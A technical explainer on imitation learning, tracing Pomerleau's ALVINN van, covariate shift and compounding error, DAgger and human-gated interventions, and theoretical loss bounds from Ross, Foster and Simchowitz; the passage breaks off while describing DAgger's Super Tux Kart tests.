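# Learning from demonstrations and interventions instead of autonomous exploration

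## How an agent can learn from an expert instead of from its own failures

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from the actions of someone who already knows how to do it. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty for the outcome, and shifts its behavior toward actions that scored higher. Engineers have used imitation for self-driving cars, helicopters, robot arms and game-playing programs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, say imitation is appealing because showing a behavior is often easier than writing a reward that produces it, and because the system doesn't need to explore. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which a person can demonstrate far more easily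 than specify.

The need to explore matters most where mistakes do damage, because an agent exploring on its own finds out that an action is disastrous by taking it or a similar one. A simulator can be restarted after such a mistake, but a real car may be destroyed. In his Carnegie Mellon University doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) argued that trial and error suits outdoor driving badly because a single mistake could damage the vehicle beyond repair. He also identified a difficulty that would remain even if crashes did no damage. When the only feedback is that the vehicle has left the road, the learning procedure still has to work out which of the recent steering commands was at fault and which features of the camera image should have led to a different one.

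Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) later asked more generally how a system can explore and learn without making a single mistake that causes serious harm. They answered in *Trial without Error* that having a person ready to intervene was then the only way to prevent every catastrophe in model-free reinforcement learning, where the system has no internal model for predicting what its actions will do.

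### A van that learned to steer from its driver

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) is an early and unusually well-documented case of learning from an expert. Dean Pomerleau built it in the late 1980s to steer the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van with a camera. As Pomerleau reported in *ALVINN*, the first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, for which the computer could work out the correct steering, and then drove the van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus. A later version, which learned from a human driver, illustrates the vocabulary of the field.

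A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action from what it observes. ALVINN's policy was a small neural network that took in a picture of 30 by 32 pixels, passed it through five intermediate units, and produced activity in 30 output units, each standing for a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. The expert is the person or system whose actions the agent learns from, in this case the driver. A demonstration is a recording of the expert doing the task, stored as pairs of observation and action, such as a picture of the road and the position of the wheel at that moment. The horizon, written T, is the number of steps in one attempt at the task. ALVINN could process 25 pictures a second, so one minute of driving could involve up to 1,500 steps.

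Behavior cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action in recorded demonstrations. It is ordinary supervised learning, like training an image classifier on labeled photographs. Training ALVINN meant comparing the network's output for each picture with the driver's steering and adjusting the connections to shrink the difference. The target output peaked at the driver's direction and fell off on either side, so a slightly wrong turn counted as a smaller error than a very wrong one. Behavior cloning uses no reward, and the expert need not be optimal. Foster and colleagues define success as doing nearly as well as the expert, however well the expert does.

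### What a good driver leaves out of the data

A good driver stays in the lane, so the recordings contain thousands of pictures from the middle of the road, almost none from its edge, and no examples of how to return to the middle. If the network steers a little too far right on one picture, the next picture shows the road from a slightly unfamiliar position. The network has less training data for that position, so it is more likely to make another mistake, and the van drifts further.

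The underlying mismatch is called covariate shift, the difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner's own actions lead it into. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) describes it as training on the expert's states but acting in the learner's, and lists several sources of the first error: too few demonstrations, imperfect training, a type of policy that cannot represent the expert's behavior, or an observation that lacks something the expert could see. Small copying errors then grow over the steps of a task, which is called compounding error. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the same feedback loop, in which unfamiliar situations make the policy less accurate and its mistakes lead it into even less familiar ones. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the horizon,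 a bound discussed in the next section. Low error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence by itself that a policy will perform well once its own actions determine what it sees next.

Before he had trained a network on any human driver, Pomerleau noted in his first paper that it would need examples of recovery as well as of accurate driving. He first considered having the driver swerve on purpose and steer back. He gave up the idea because someone would have had to switch learning off during each swerve and on again for the return, or the network would have learned to leave the road too. The driver would also have had to swerve in many different circumstances, which would have taken a long time and been dangerous in traffic.

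He manufactured the missing pictures instead. The method, which Pomerleau set out in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, takes each camera picture and shifts it in software seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of a quarter of a meter, so that the van appears to stand elsewhere on the road. The 14 new pictures also need 14 new steering directions, since the driver's own would now be wrong. In the thesis Pomerleau computed these from a simple model of how people steer. The model assumes that the driver is heading for a point in the center of the road, two to three seconds ahead. If *l* is the distance to look ahead, and *d* the distance by which the displaced van would miss that point by driving straight on, the van should follow an arc of radius

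r = (l² + d²) / 2d.

For a van half a meter off center on a straight road, looking 20 meters ahead, this gives a gentle curve with a radius of about 400 meters. After training for about five minutes while a person drove, the network could steer the van on its own, including on stretches of road it had not been trained on.

A comparison of three networks in Pomerleau's thesis indicates how much the manufactured pictures contributed. He trained each network with the same number of pictures on the same 150-meter stretch of paved bicycle path, which ended in a long right turn, and tested them on a separate 100-meter stretch at four miles per hour.

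| Training pictures | Result on the test stretch |
|---|---|
| Camera pictures only | Drove off the right side of the path |
| Camera pictures plus shifted and rotated copies | Followed the whole stretch, on average 28.9 cm right of center (standard deviation 62.7 cm) |
| The same, plus a store of earlier pictures | Followed the whole stretch, on average 2.7 cm right of center (standard deviation 14.8 cm) |

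Pomerleau said the first network left the road because training had ended with a long right turn, which biased it toward turning right. So the comparison shows that the network needed more varied data, but it does not separate the effect of missing recovery examples from the effect of too many recent right turns.

Shifting the pictures also required knowing a good deal about the task, including where the camera sat, that the ground was roughly flat, and how people steer. Where that knowledge was wrong, the network learned the error. An early method of filling in the blank margin of a shifted picture smeared the lane markings sideways, and the network learned to steer by the length of the smear, which doesn't exist on real roads. A better method cut the steering error on test pictures by 37%. Shifted pictures also did not help with unfamiliar scenes that the van's own steering had not caused.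 On a highway, a guardrail where the training pictures had shown grass more than doubled the steering error, and Pomerleau judged that the network would have crashed there if it had been driving. He had to handle such cases separately, by adding artificial objects to the training pictures.

### Four ways to learn

Shifting camera images to simulate mistakes works for driving on a flat road. For most tasks, nobody can compute what the world would have looked like after a mistake or what the expert would have done about it, so data on recovery have to come from another source, such as the learner's own behavior while an expert supervises.

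DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the standard method of this kind. The learner acts, the expert labels the situations it reaches with the action he would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced the method. On the Navlab, the partly trained network would drive while a person turned a second wheel that recorded his steering but didn't control the vehicle.

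In an intervention, the expert blocks or replaces the learner's action, or takes control for a time, as a person in the Navlab would by grabbing the steering wheel. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes the human as a supervisor who watches the agent perform the task and overrides it to prevent unsafe behavior that may end in catastrophe.

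*PredActor* (2026), a paper on humanoid robot control, points out that descriptions of such methods often don't distinguish between who visits a situation, who supplies the label, and what goes into the training data. The table lists these separately, along with who can do harm in the process.

| Way to learn | Who controls the machine during training | Who supplies the right action | Which situations enter the data | Who can cause a failure during training |
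|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous exploration | The learner | Nobody; a reward or penalty scores the outcome | Those the learner reaches, failures included | The learner |
| Behavior cloning | The expert | The expert, by doing the task | Those the expert reaches | The expert |
| DAgger-style labeling | The learner, or learner and expert by turns | The expert, by naming an action for each situation | Those the learner, or the two together, reach | Mainly the learner |
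| Takeover by the expert | The learner until the expert steps in, then the expert | The expert, while in control | In HG-DAgger, those between takeover and return of control | The learner, if the expert steps in too late; the expert, while in control |

Problems with DAgger led safety-minded researchers to turn to expert takeovers. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) objected that DAgger gathers data while an incompletely trained policy has partial or complete control of the machine. They also argued that the quality of the labels suffers, because people steer by feeling how the vehicle responds and can't do so when the wheel does nothing or works only at random moments. In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the expert takes control when he sees danger, keeps it without interruption, and hands it back once the situation is safe. HG-DAgger adds only his actions during these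 recoveries to the data.

A method is human-gated if the person decides when control passes to the expert, and robot-gated if the machine decides, for example because the situation looks novel or risky. Human gating depends on the person reacting quickly, since a van at 50 miles per hour covers about 22 meters in one second. Kelly and colleagues state that their human-gated method does not suit settings where the expert cannot quickly recognize a dangerous situation and react to it.

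Real systems often combine these approaches. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews several robots that use reinforcement learning while a person stands by to take over, so the robots explore autonomously and receive corrections in the same session.

### What "without failing" can mean

A claim that an agent learned without failing may mean that the learner caused no failures while someone collected the data. Behavior cloning always meets this standard because the learner controls nothing during data collection. During ALVINN's training runs, for example, a person drove the van, so its safety depended on that driver.

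The claim may instead mean that the finished policy causes no failures in use. Safe training does not ensure this. The network that drove off the bicycle path had caused no failures in training, and it drove off partly because what it had seen lacked variety. Conversely, a policy that crashed many times in training may drive well afterwards, so the two claims need separate evidence.

In the strictest sense, learning without failure means that nobody ever failed, including the expert. Under Pomerleau's swerving plan, the learner would have avoided failure, but the expert would have made mistakes on purpose. Experts also make mistakes by accident. Pomerleau found that a driver's momentary lapses ended up in the training data, and that one scheme for refreshing the data kept those examples longest because it discarded the pictures on which the network did best. He removed them by also deleting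 examples at random. Bad habits are harder to filter out than lapses. In a simulated driving game from 1987 that he describes, a network trained by an aggressive player drove recklessly and tended to cut off other cars. Even an expert who gives flawless demonstrations may have learned from failure. A careful driver presumably owes some skill to near misses and to other people's accidents.

How much a mistake matters depends on whether it can be corrected. If a car drifts half a meter off center, a competent driver can bring it back within seconds and continue the trip normally. Ross and colleagues measure this with a recovery cost, u, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from the next step on. It is small when the expert can quickly return to where he would have been without the mistake. A catastrophe is a failure that cannot be undone, or that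 the overseer would not accept under any circumstances. The same event can be recoverable for one machine and catastrophic for another. Pomerleau observed that the roboticist Rodney Brooks's shoebox-sized robots can bump into an obstacle and then find a way around it, but a six-ton truck traveling at 55 miles per hour cannot.

DAgger lets the learner drift into a mistake, has the expert label the correct action, and uses that label to improve the next policy. This is sensible when the mistake is recoverable, but a label comes too late to prevent a collision. The expert has to take over before the final action, based on a judgment about what would have happened next. The data then include the approach to a collision but never the collision itself, so the learner gets its limits of safe behavior from the expert's sense of danger. Those limits will be narrower than the road requires if the expert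 is nervous, and may be too wide if the expert is overconfident.

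## What proofs say about learning from demonstrations alone

Because of covariate shift, a policy with low prediction error on the expert's recordings may still perform poorly in use, and researchers have tried to prove how poorly. The classic result, from Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), is that the worst-case loss grows with the square of the horizon. Later proofs show that this is too pessimistic for some tasks and much too optimistic for others.

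### Where the square of the horizon comes from

Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, so an attempt of T steps costs at most T. Write J(π) for the expected total cost of the learner's policy π, and J(π*) for the expert's. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert visits. In the form that Ross and colleagues give it, the bound is

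J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The proof compares an expert and a learner that start the same attempt and meet the same random events, such as gusts of wind, at the same moments. Until their actions first differ, they pass through the same situations, so the error rate measured on the expert's data applies to the learner too. If that rate is ε at every step, the chance that they have differed by step t is at most tε. After the first difference, the learner may reach situations absent from the recordings, where the measured error rate no longer limits its errors. The proof therefore assumes the maximum cost of 1 at that step and every later one. Summing tε over steps 1 to T gives εT(T + 1)/2, or roughly T²ε/2. If the errors cluster at the start of the task, more steps follow each one, and the total can reach twice that amount, which is the theorem's T²ε.

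Suppose a policy errs once in a thousand steps in situations the expert encounters (ε = 0.001), and the task has 100 steps (T = 100). If every step after the first error is lost, the expected loss is about T²ε/2 = 5 steps, because about one attempt in ten contains an error and that error ruins half of the attempt on average. If each error spoiled only its own step, the expected loss would be Tε = 0.1 steps, fifty times less. Doubling the task to 200 steps roughly quadruples the loss when errors ruin all later steps, but only doubles it when they don't.

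A more careful proof could not remove the square, because the loss does grow this way in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite examples, including one by Kääriäinen (2006) on predicting a sequence when each prediction takes the previous output as its input. That input is always correct in training, but in use it is the policy's own output, so one error makes the following outputs wrong until a second error reverses it. Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes for the same 100 steps and error rate of 0.001.

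The bound describes the worst possible task, and on long tasks it soon stops being informative. An attempt's total cost can't exceed T, so the bound rules nothing out once Tε reaches 1. At an error rate of 0.001, that happens after 1,000 steps, or 40 seconds of driving at ALVINN's 25 pictures a second. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests reading T as an effective horizon, the length of time over which one mistake can go on causing others. This horizon is much shorter than the trip for a car that drifts back into its lane within a second, but it extends to the end of the task when a mistake can't be undone.

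### Counting errors by the attempt instead of by the step

The quadratic bound became a standard reason for preferring methods in which the expert keeps correcting the learner. Foster and colleagues revisited the bound by studying how the loss depends on the number of demonstrations. In the older argument, n demonstrations reduce the error per step to the order of 1/n, and the bound above multiplies that error by T². Neither step can be improved by itself, but Foster and colleagues obtained a much better result with an argument that doesn't use the error per step.

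Their theorem uses rewards instead of costs, and the following symbols:

- J(π) is now the expected total reward of a policy, and π̂ is the policy that training produces.
- R is the range of the total reward: every attempt earns between 0 and R.
- n is the number of demonstrations, each one a complete attempt by the expert.
- Π is the policy class, the set of policies that training can choose from, and |Π| is the number of policies in it.
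- δ is a small probability, fixed in advance, that the recordings are so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then falls short of the expert by no more than

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The horizon T does not appear explicitly, but it can still enter through R, if longer attempts earn more reward, or through |Π|, if longer tasks need a larger set of policies.

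The theorem requires that the expert always act the same way in the same situation, and that the expert's policy belong to Π, a condition called realizability. Training must also minimize the logarithmic loss, which is log(1/p) for each recorded action, where p is the probability the policy gave to that action. The loss is about 0.1 for an action given a probability of 90%, and 4.6 for one given 1%. The sum of these losses over a demonstration measures how improbable the expert's whole sequence of choices was under the policy. Minimizing the loss selects the policy that makes the complete recordings most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood estimation.

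The proof bounds q, the probability that the learner and expert disagree on at least one action in an attempt. Without a disagreement, the learner earns exactly what the expert would have earned, and with one it loses at most R, so its expected loss is at most Rq. The value of q is the same whether the expert or the learner has control, because the two attempts are identical up to the first disagreement. This handles covariate shift, since the rate of disagreement per attempt measured on the expert's recordings is also the rate when the learner acts. Standard results on maximum likelihood limit how far the learner's complete attempts can differ statistically from the expert's, and for a deterministic expert this keeps q below 8 log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

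In the earlier example, q was about 0.1, a hundred times the per-step error ε. The older argument uses the data to bound ε, then multiplies by T to get a bound for a whole attempt. Foster and colleagues bound q directly, so they don't need to multiply by T.

How much this helps depends on whether the learner can use the same policy at every step. A driver's rule for staying in the lane is the same in the first minute and the tenth, so each recorded step gives the learner information about all the others. If the learner needs a separate policy for each step, it has only n examples for each, and the factor of T returns. The table shows how the guaranteed loss grows, leaving out constants and δ. In the right-hand column, |Π₁| is the number of candidate policies at a single step.

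| | One policy shared across all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward between 0 and R, whatever the horizon | R · log\|Π\| / n | T · R · log\|Π₁\| / n |
| Up to 1 unit of reward at every step, so R = T | T · log\|Π\| / n | T² · log\|Π₁\| / n |

The old quadratic result still holds in the bottom right corner. In the bottom left, the loss grows in proportion to T, and no method can do better on every problem of that kind. Foster and colleagues prove this limit with only two states, two actions and two candidate policies, and it applies even to methods that let the expert correct the learner.

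### What happens when the assumptions fail

Human experts don't act identically every time. For example, a driver who passes the same parked car twice will leave slightly different gaps. For such experts, the guaranteed limit on loss falls only as 1/√n, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues show that this slower rate is unavoidable in the worst case, although the size of the slow term depends on how much the expert's random choices affect the reward. Variation that doesn't affect the reward adds nothing to that term.

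Realizability is harder to defend. Bagnell had called it far too strict in general, and wrote that algorithms that need it tend to perform poorly. For example, a camera-based policy can't reproduce the choices of a driver who also hears a siren. Suppose the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε₀ per step. Foster and colleagues show that cloning by minimizing the number of mismatched actions then has a guarantee of order RT(log|Π|/n + ε₀), and that in general this can't be improved. The factor of T returns, and more demonstrations don't reduce the part of the loss that comes from ε₀. They recover a guarantee free of T only under a stricter condition, which requires some policy in the class to match the expert closely over complete attempts.

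*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also suggests that a policy's inability to represent the expert may matter more than a shortage of data. In its experiments, the loss from behavior cloning depended strongly on the horizon when the learner could see only part of the situation. The paper contrasts this with the tests by Foster and colleagues, where the policy class did contain the expert.

Foster and colleagues designed those tests to meet their assumptions. In Walker2d, a simulator, a two-legged figure walks by moving six joints. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the player shoots enemies, choosing among nine actions from the screen image. The expert in both was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, made deterministic by always using its average or most probable action. The imitator had the same architecture with fresh random weights, so it could in principle match the expert exactly.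 The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards to keep the expert's average total reward the same.

The imitator's shortfall in Walker2d hardly changed with the horizon. In BeamRider it shrank slightly as attempts became longer, perhaps because a longer demonstration contains more examples. The shortfall grew a little with the horizon in a simple car game with obstacles, and clearly in a task of closing open brackets in the right order. In both of these tasks, the experts' networks had larger weights at longer horizons, which Foster and colleagues took as a sign that the task itself had become more complex and needed a richer policy class. That explanation fits the theorem, but the size of the weights is only a rough proxy for complexity. The experiments show that a long horizon is not necessarily harmful by itself. They don't show how often a human expert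 and a real robot satisfy the conditions.

### What a 1/n guarantee means for disasters

Foster and colleagues do not discuss catastrophes, but one can apply their theorem by choosing the reward suitably. Give an attempt a reward of 1 if it ends without a catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't. The total reward then lies between 0 and 1, so R = 1, and J is the probability of avoiding disaster. It follows that

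(learner's chance of disaster) − (expert's chance of disaster) ≤ 8 · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

This reading is an inference from the theorem, which gives an upper bound on the risk. The real risk may be far lower, for instance if most deviations from the expert are harmless, but the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/n.

With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 140/n. A thousand demonstrations guarantee that the learner adds at most 14 percentage points to the expert's risk per attempt, and ten thousand lower this to 1.4 points. To guarantee an added risk of at most one in a million, the expert would have to record about 140 million demonstrations. If the finished policy makes as many attempts as the expert recorded, the guarantee allows about 140 extra disasters in expectation, whether that number is a thousand or a billion.

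Even a small neural network belongs to a much larger class than this. ALVINN's network has 4,950 connections if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Storing each connection in 16 bits allows 2 to the power of 79,200 different networks, and the bound would then require about 440,000 demonstrations before it guaranteed anything. Counting every possible network is a crude way to measure complexity, and finer measures can give smaller figures. Still, the calculation suggests using the theorem to understand how risk scales with data, not to certify a particular machine.

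A simple example suggests that, without further assumptions, no proof could replace 1/n with something that falls much faster. Suppose a dangerous situation arises on average once in a thousand attempts, the expert always handles it, and nothing else in the task hints at the right response. A set of a thousand demonstrations will miss that situation about 37% of the time. If the learner then guesses wrong, it will have a disaster about once in a thousand attempts, while the expert has none. Prediction error on the recordings won't reveal this problem, because the recordings don't contain the situation. A learner can do better if the right response carries over from situations it has seen, but this depends on the task and can't be determined from the number of demonstrations.

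Variation in the expert's style matters less here than the square-root rate suggests. In Foster and colleagues' refined bound, the square-root term depends on the variance of the expert's reward. If the expert has a catastrophe with probability p, that variance is p(1 − p), which is close to zero for a careful expert. As long as p is no larger than about 1/n, the bound again shrinks like 1/n, up to a factor of log n. A safe driver can therefore take corners differently every day without weakening the guarantee, provided the policy class can represent that variety.

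### When actions lie on a continuous scale

The bounds above count a step as correct if the learner chooses the expert's action. That makes sense for moves in a board game, but robots mostly choose numbers, such as a steering angle or the force of a motor, and a learner almost never matches the expert's number exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that when every action is slightly off, the resulting errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even under conditions that seem favorable.

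One of those conditions is a strong form of stability, in which the effect of a push at any moment fades exponentially, both when the machine receives no commands and when the expert controls it. The expert is deterministic and smooth, so a small change in the situation changes his action only a little. The analysis first covers learners that are "simple" in a similar sense, meaning that their policies respond smoothly to the current situation and any randomness in their actions is the same in every situation.

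They construct a family of such tasks in which supervised learning can make the average distance between learner's and expert's actions small, at a level e that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. For any method that produces simple policies, some task in the family nevertheless leads to an execution cost of at least the order of

1.05^T · e,

until the cost reaches a ceiling set by how sharply the policy may bend. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. It doesn't matter how the method uses the demonstrations. The result covers behavior cloning, methods that first infer a reward from the expert's behavior, and methods that are told the true cost, provided that the learner never tries anything out on the machine.

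The core of the proof is a pair of systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Setting the free parameter in Simchowitz and colleagues' example to 0.4 gives the following pair. The state consists of two numbers, x and y, and the agent adds u to the first and v to the second at each step:

- System A: the next x is 1.4x + 0.6y + u, and the next y is −0.6x + 0.2y + v.
- System B: the next x is −0.9x + 0.6y + u, and the next y is 0.2y + v.

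Every demonstration from this part of the task starts with x = 0. The expert then plays u = −0.6y and v = 0 in both systems, which keeps x at zero and shrinks y to a fifth of its value at each step. The recordings from the two systems are identical, so no analysis of them can determine which system produced them.

If x were not zero, the expert in system A would add −1.4x to his action and the expert in system B would add 0.9x, which in each case would bring x back to zero in one step. The learner has to choose some response ax without having seen either. If it otherwise copies the recorded behavior, so that u = ax − 0.6y, then x is multiplied at each step by 1.4 + a in system A and by −0.9 + a in system B. For x to shrink, a must lie between −2.4 and −0.4 in system A and between −0.1 and 1.9 in system B, so no value of a works in both. The best compromise is a = −0.25, with which the size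 of x grows by 15% a step in either system. An initial error of 0.001 becomes an error of about 1 after 50 steps.

An agent that did nothing would be safe in both systems, because x and y fade by themselves. In system A, the influence of y limits x, and the expert's −0.6y cancels that influence. An agent that copies the expert therefore removes a natural safeguard without adding the reaction to x that the expert would use when needed.

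The learner still has to make a first error for this to start. Simchowitz and colleagues cause one by starting half of the attempts in a second region, where the expert's action follows a curve that a finite number of examples can't determine exactly. The learner's first action in that region is slightly wrong and moves it to a nonzero x, where the expert never goes because his first action is exactly right.

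In a simulation of the difficult stable system, prediction error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while the policy performed worse when run, so prediction error was a misleading way to choose the best version of the policy. Random commands did better than any trained policy because the system's own stability absorbed the noise.

### Ways out, and a case without one

The argument depends on the learner not knowing how the machine responds. If the learner knew which system it was controlling, it could consider only policies that keep that system stable, and so prevent its errors from compounding. Pomerleau's geometric model of the van and the road supplied some of this knowledge, which his demonstrations did not.

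Less simple policies can also avoid compounding error. In a one-dimensional version of the puzzle, the learner doesn't know whether the system will push its error in the same direction or flip it. A policy with memory can compare the situation before and after its first action, work out which is happening, and cancel the error from then on. It learns from its own small mistake while in use, which a policy that sees only the present situation can't do. Committing to several actions in advance can also help. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves a smaller bound on compounding error for policies that do this.

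These escapes no longer work in general if the machine is unstable without the expert's control, as a bicycle is without a rider. For a family of such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that every method that learns only from demonstrations can have a task error of order 2^T · e, up to a constant ceiling, even if its policy is random, abrupt or dependent on its whole history. If e is one part in a billion, the task error reaches that ceiling in 30 steps. The proof requires a system with enough dimensions, at least 43 for a task of 100 steps, and it shows that such hard systems exist, not that every unstable machine is one.

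The pair of systems was indistinguishable because the expert never left the line x = 0. Simchowitz and colleagues show that behavior cloning avoids the exponential growth, even on unstable machines, if the expert's situations are well spread. Roughly, this means that at each step after the first they cover a region in every direction, with a probability that varies gradually and few cases near the region's edge. If the expert also keeps the machine stable and both policies are smooth, a small enough prediction error leads to an execution error that grows only in proportion to T, apart from a small term for the cases near the edge.

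Spread-out data show how the expert reacts to small deviations, information that ALVINN had to get artificially from shifted pictures. To record these reactions, someone has to visit the situations where they occur. An expert can do so by accepting random disturbances to his own actions, but the spread that the theorem requires may be dangerous near a cliff or a pedestrian.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

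A bound with no factor of the horizon is compatible with one exponential in it because n demonstrations can teach different things in the two settings. When an agent chooses from a short list of actions, enough data can make it choose exactly what the expert would have chosen throughout most attempts. The chance q of at least one disagreement in an attempt is then small, and an attempt with no disagreement has no error to compound.

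On a continuous scale, q is usually 1. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that estimates a smooth curve from n exact samples. The estimate's typical distance from the curve can shrink like 1/n, but the probability that it misses the exact value at a new point remains 100%. Foster and colleagues' inequality still holds, but with q equal to 1 it guarantees only that the learner loses no more than R. The loss then depends on how the machine responds to a tiny discrepancy, and therefore on the stability of the combined system.

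The Walker2d results don't refute the exponential bound either, although the simulated figure has continuous actions. The bound shows that simple imitators fail on some systems that look benign. In Walker2d, a close copy of the expert happened to be good enough for 500 steps.

Engineers can turn a continuous action into a choice from a list by dividing its range into bins, as ALVINN did with its 30 steering directions. The learner can then match the expert's bin exactly, but no amount of data removes the rounding error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that, with the logarithmic loss, the effect of this error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable around the expert's path and a small change in the situation changes the probabilities of the binned actions only slightly. Cao and Xie also warn that bins learned from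 data can have a small average rounding error on the demonstrations and still violate the second condition, which can lead to large losses. Evenly spaced bins are less prone to this problem. Checking stability requires knowing how the machine responds to actions the expert did not take, which demonstrations alone may not show.

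## What proofs say about adding expert corrections

DAgger adds expert labels for the situations the learner's own mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues proved that this can make the bound on the learner's error grow with the horizon instead of its square, provided the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes with little loss. Theorists have since disagreed about whether the corrections are worth collecting even under that condition.

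### How DAgger works

The algorithm runs in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner fits a first policy to the recordings by behavior cloning.
2. In each later round i, learner and expert can share control. At every step the machine carries out the expert's action with probability β_i and the learner's with probability 1 − β_i.
3. The expert labels every situation that comes up with the action he would choose, whoever had control at the time.
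4. The learner adds these pairs to the data from all earlier rounds and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. After the last round, a test on further attempts picks the best of all the policies.

The mixing weight β is 1 in the first round, so the expert has full control. After that it can drop straight to 0 or shrink by a fixed factor, for example from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. A gradual handover keeps the poor early policies from filling the data with situations that a better policy would never reach. Ross and colleagues require only that the average of β over all rounds go to zero, because the finished policy has to act alone. The weight gives little protection against accidents, because a random draw decides who acts at each step and the learner may have control when a wrong action is fatal.

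### From "no regret" to a bound on the loss

The proof borrows an idea from online learning, the study of decisions made before their score is known. In round i the learner commits to a policy π_i, and only the attempts that follow show which situations this policy reaches. Let ℓ_i(π) be the training loss of a policy π on the situations of round i. The theorem requires a loss at least as large as the policy's rate of disagreement with the expert. After N rounds, one can look back and find the single policy that would have had the lowest average loss over all of them. The average regret is the amount by which the policies actually used did worse:

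(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π).

A method has "no regret" if this difference goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Step 4 of DAgger, which picks the policy that best fits all the data so far, has this property if the loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it curves upward everywhere like a bowl. The squared error of a linear controller can be strongly convex, but the loss of a neural network, as a function of its weights, generally isn't.

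Suppose the best policy in hindsight has an average loss of ε. If the learning algorithm has no regret, the policies used in training also have an average loss close to ε, each measured in situations that the policy reached largely by its own actions. At least one of these policies must do as well as the average. DAgger therefore yields a policy with a low error rate in the situations it causes itself, whereas cloning controls the error rate only in the situations the expert reaches.

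Ross and colleagues then convert this error rate into a cost by swapping the learner for the expert one step at a time. Imagine a series of attempts. The expert takes every step of the first one. In the next, the learner takes step 1 and the expert takes the rest, then the learner takes steps 1 and 2, and so on until the learner takes all T steps. Neighboring attempts differ only in who takes a single step, and the expert finishes both. If learner and expert would choose the same action at that step, the two attempts cost the same. If not, the difference is at most the recovery cost u. The learner's own actions led up to the step, so the probability of a disagreement there is, on average over the steps, at most ε. Adding up the T differences gives

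J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

For DAgger itself, the theorem adds a constant that doesn't grow with T. The guarantee also relies on some policy in the class copying the expert well in whatever situations training reaches. *Physical AI* similarly notes that the bound depends on the loss achievable in those situations. If no policy in the class can reproduce the expert's recoveries, ε is large and the guarantee is weak.

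### A wide shoulder and a cliff

The drive in the cloning example had 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001. If the road has a wide shoulder, a wrong turn might add one unit of loss before the expert could return the car to its lane, so u = 1 and the bound is 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If the road runs beside a cliff, a wrong turn at the start loses all 100 steps, so u = 100 and the bound is 10, the same as the T²ε of cloning. The average loss would be ten steps if one car in ten went over the edge at the start, however well the expert would have driven afterwards.

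The comparison slightly favors DAgger, because its ε is measured in the situations the learner reaches, where copying the expert may be harder than on the expert's own route. The cliff's bound also reflects a real limit, not just a weakness of the proof. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) shows that when a mistake can add a loss proportional to T, an error rate of κ in a single situation can produce a total loss of order κT², even if the expert answers questions throughout training.

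Most roads have a shoulder, with only short stretches beside a cliff. The theorem uses the largest u anywhere, so a single dangerous step can raise the bound for the whole trip to 10. The swapping argument allows a finer calculation because it treats each step separately. If u were 100 at 5 of the 100 steps and 1 at the other 95, with an error probability of 0.001 at every step, the total would be 5 × 0.001 × 100 + 95 × 0.001 × 1, or about 0.6. The five steps beside the cliff account for 84% of that total. If the expert can answer only a limited number of questions, they would be best used on those five steps, but plain DAgger spreads them over everything the learner encounters.

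Irreversible mistakes also make training longer. When each round consists of only a few attempts, the proof requires on the order of u²T² rounds. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 rounds for the road with a shoulder and 100 million for the cliff. The learner drives in nearly all of these rounds, and a car that goes over the cliff can't collect data for later ones.

The recovery cost also reflects only the expert's ability to recover. A skilled driver may recover from a skid when a learner with a slower camera can't. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) leaves open whether the expert's ability to recover is the right measure of difficulty when the learner can't fully imitate the expert. For such a learner, the bound above would have a small u but a large ε, since the learner would keep making wrong choices throughout the skid.

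### Tests in games where falling is free

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on Star Track, which floats in space, so the learner could fall off at any point. A person demonstrated the steering. The policy was a weighted sum of the colors in a 25-by-19-pixel image, recomputed five times a second. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labeled situations.

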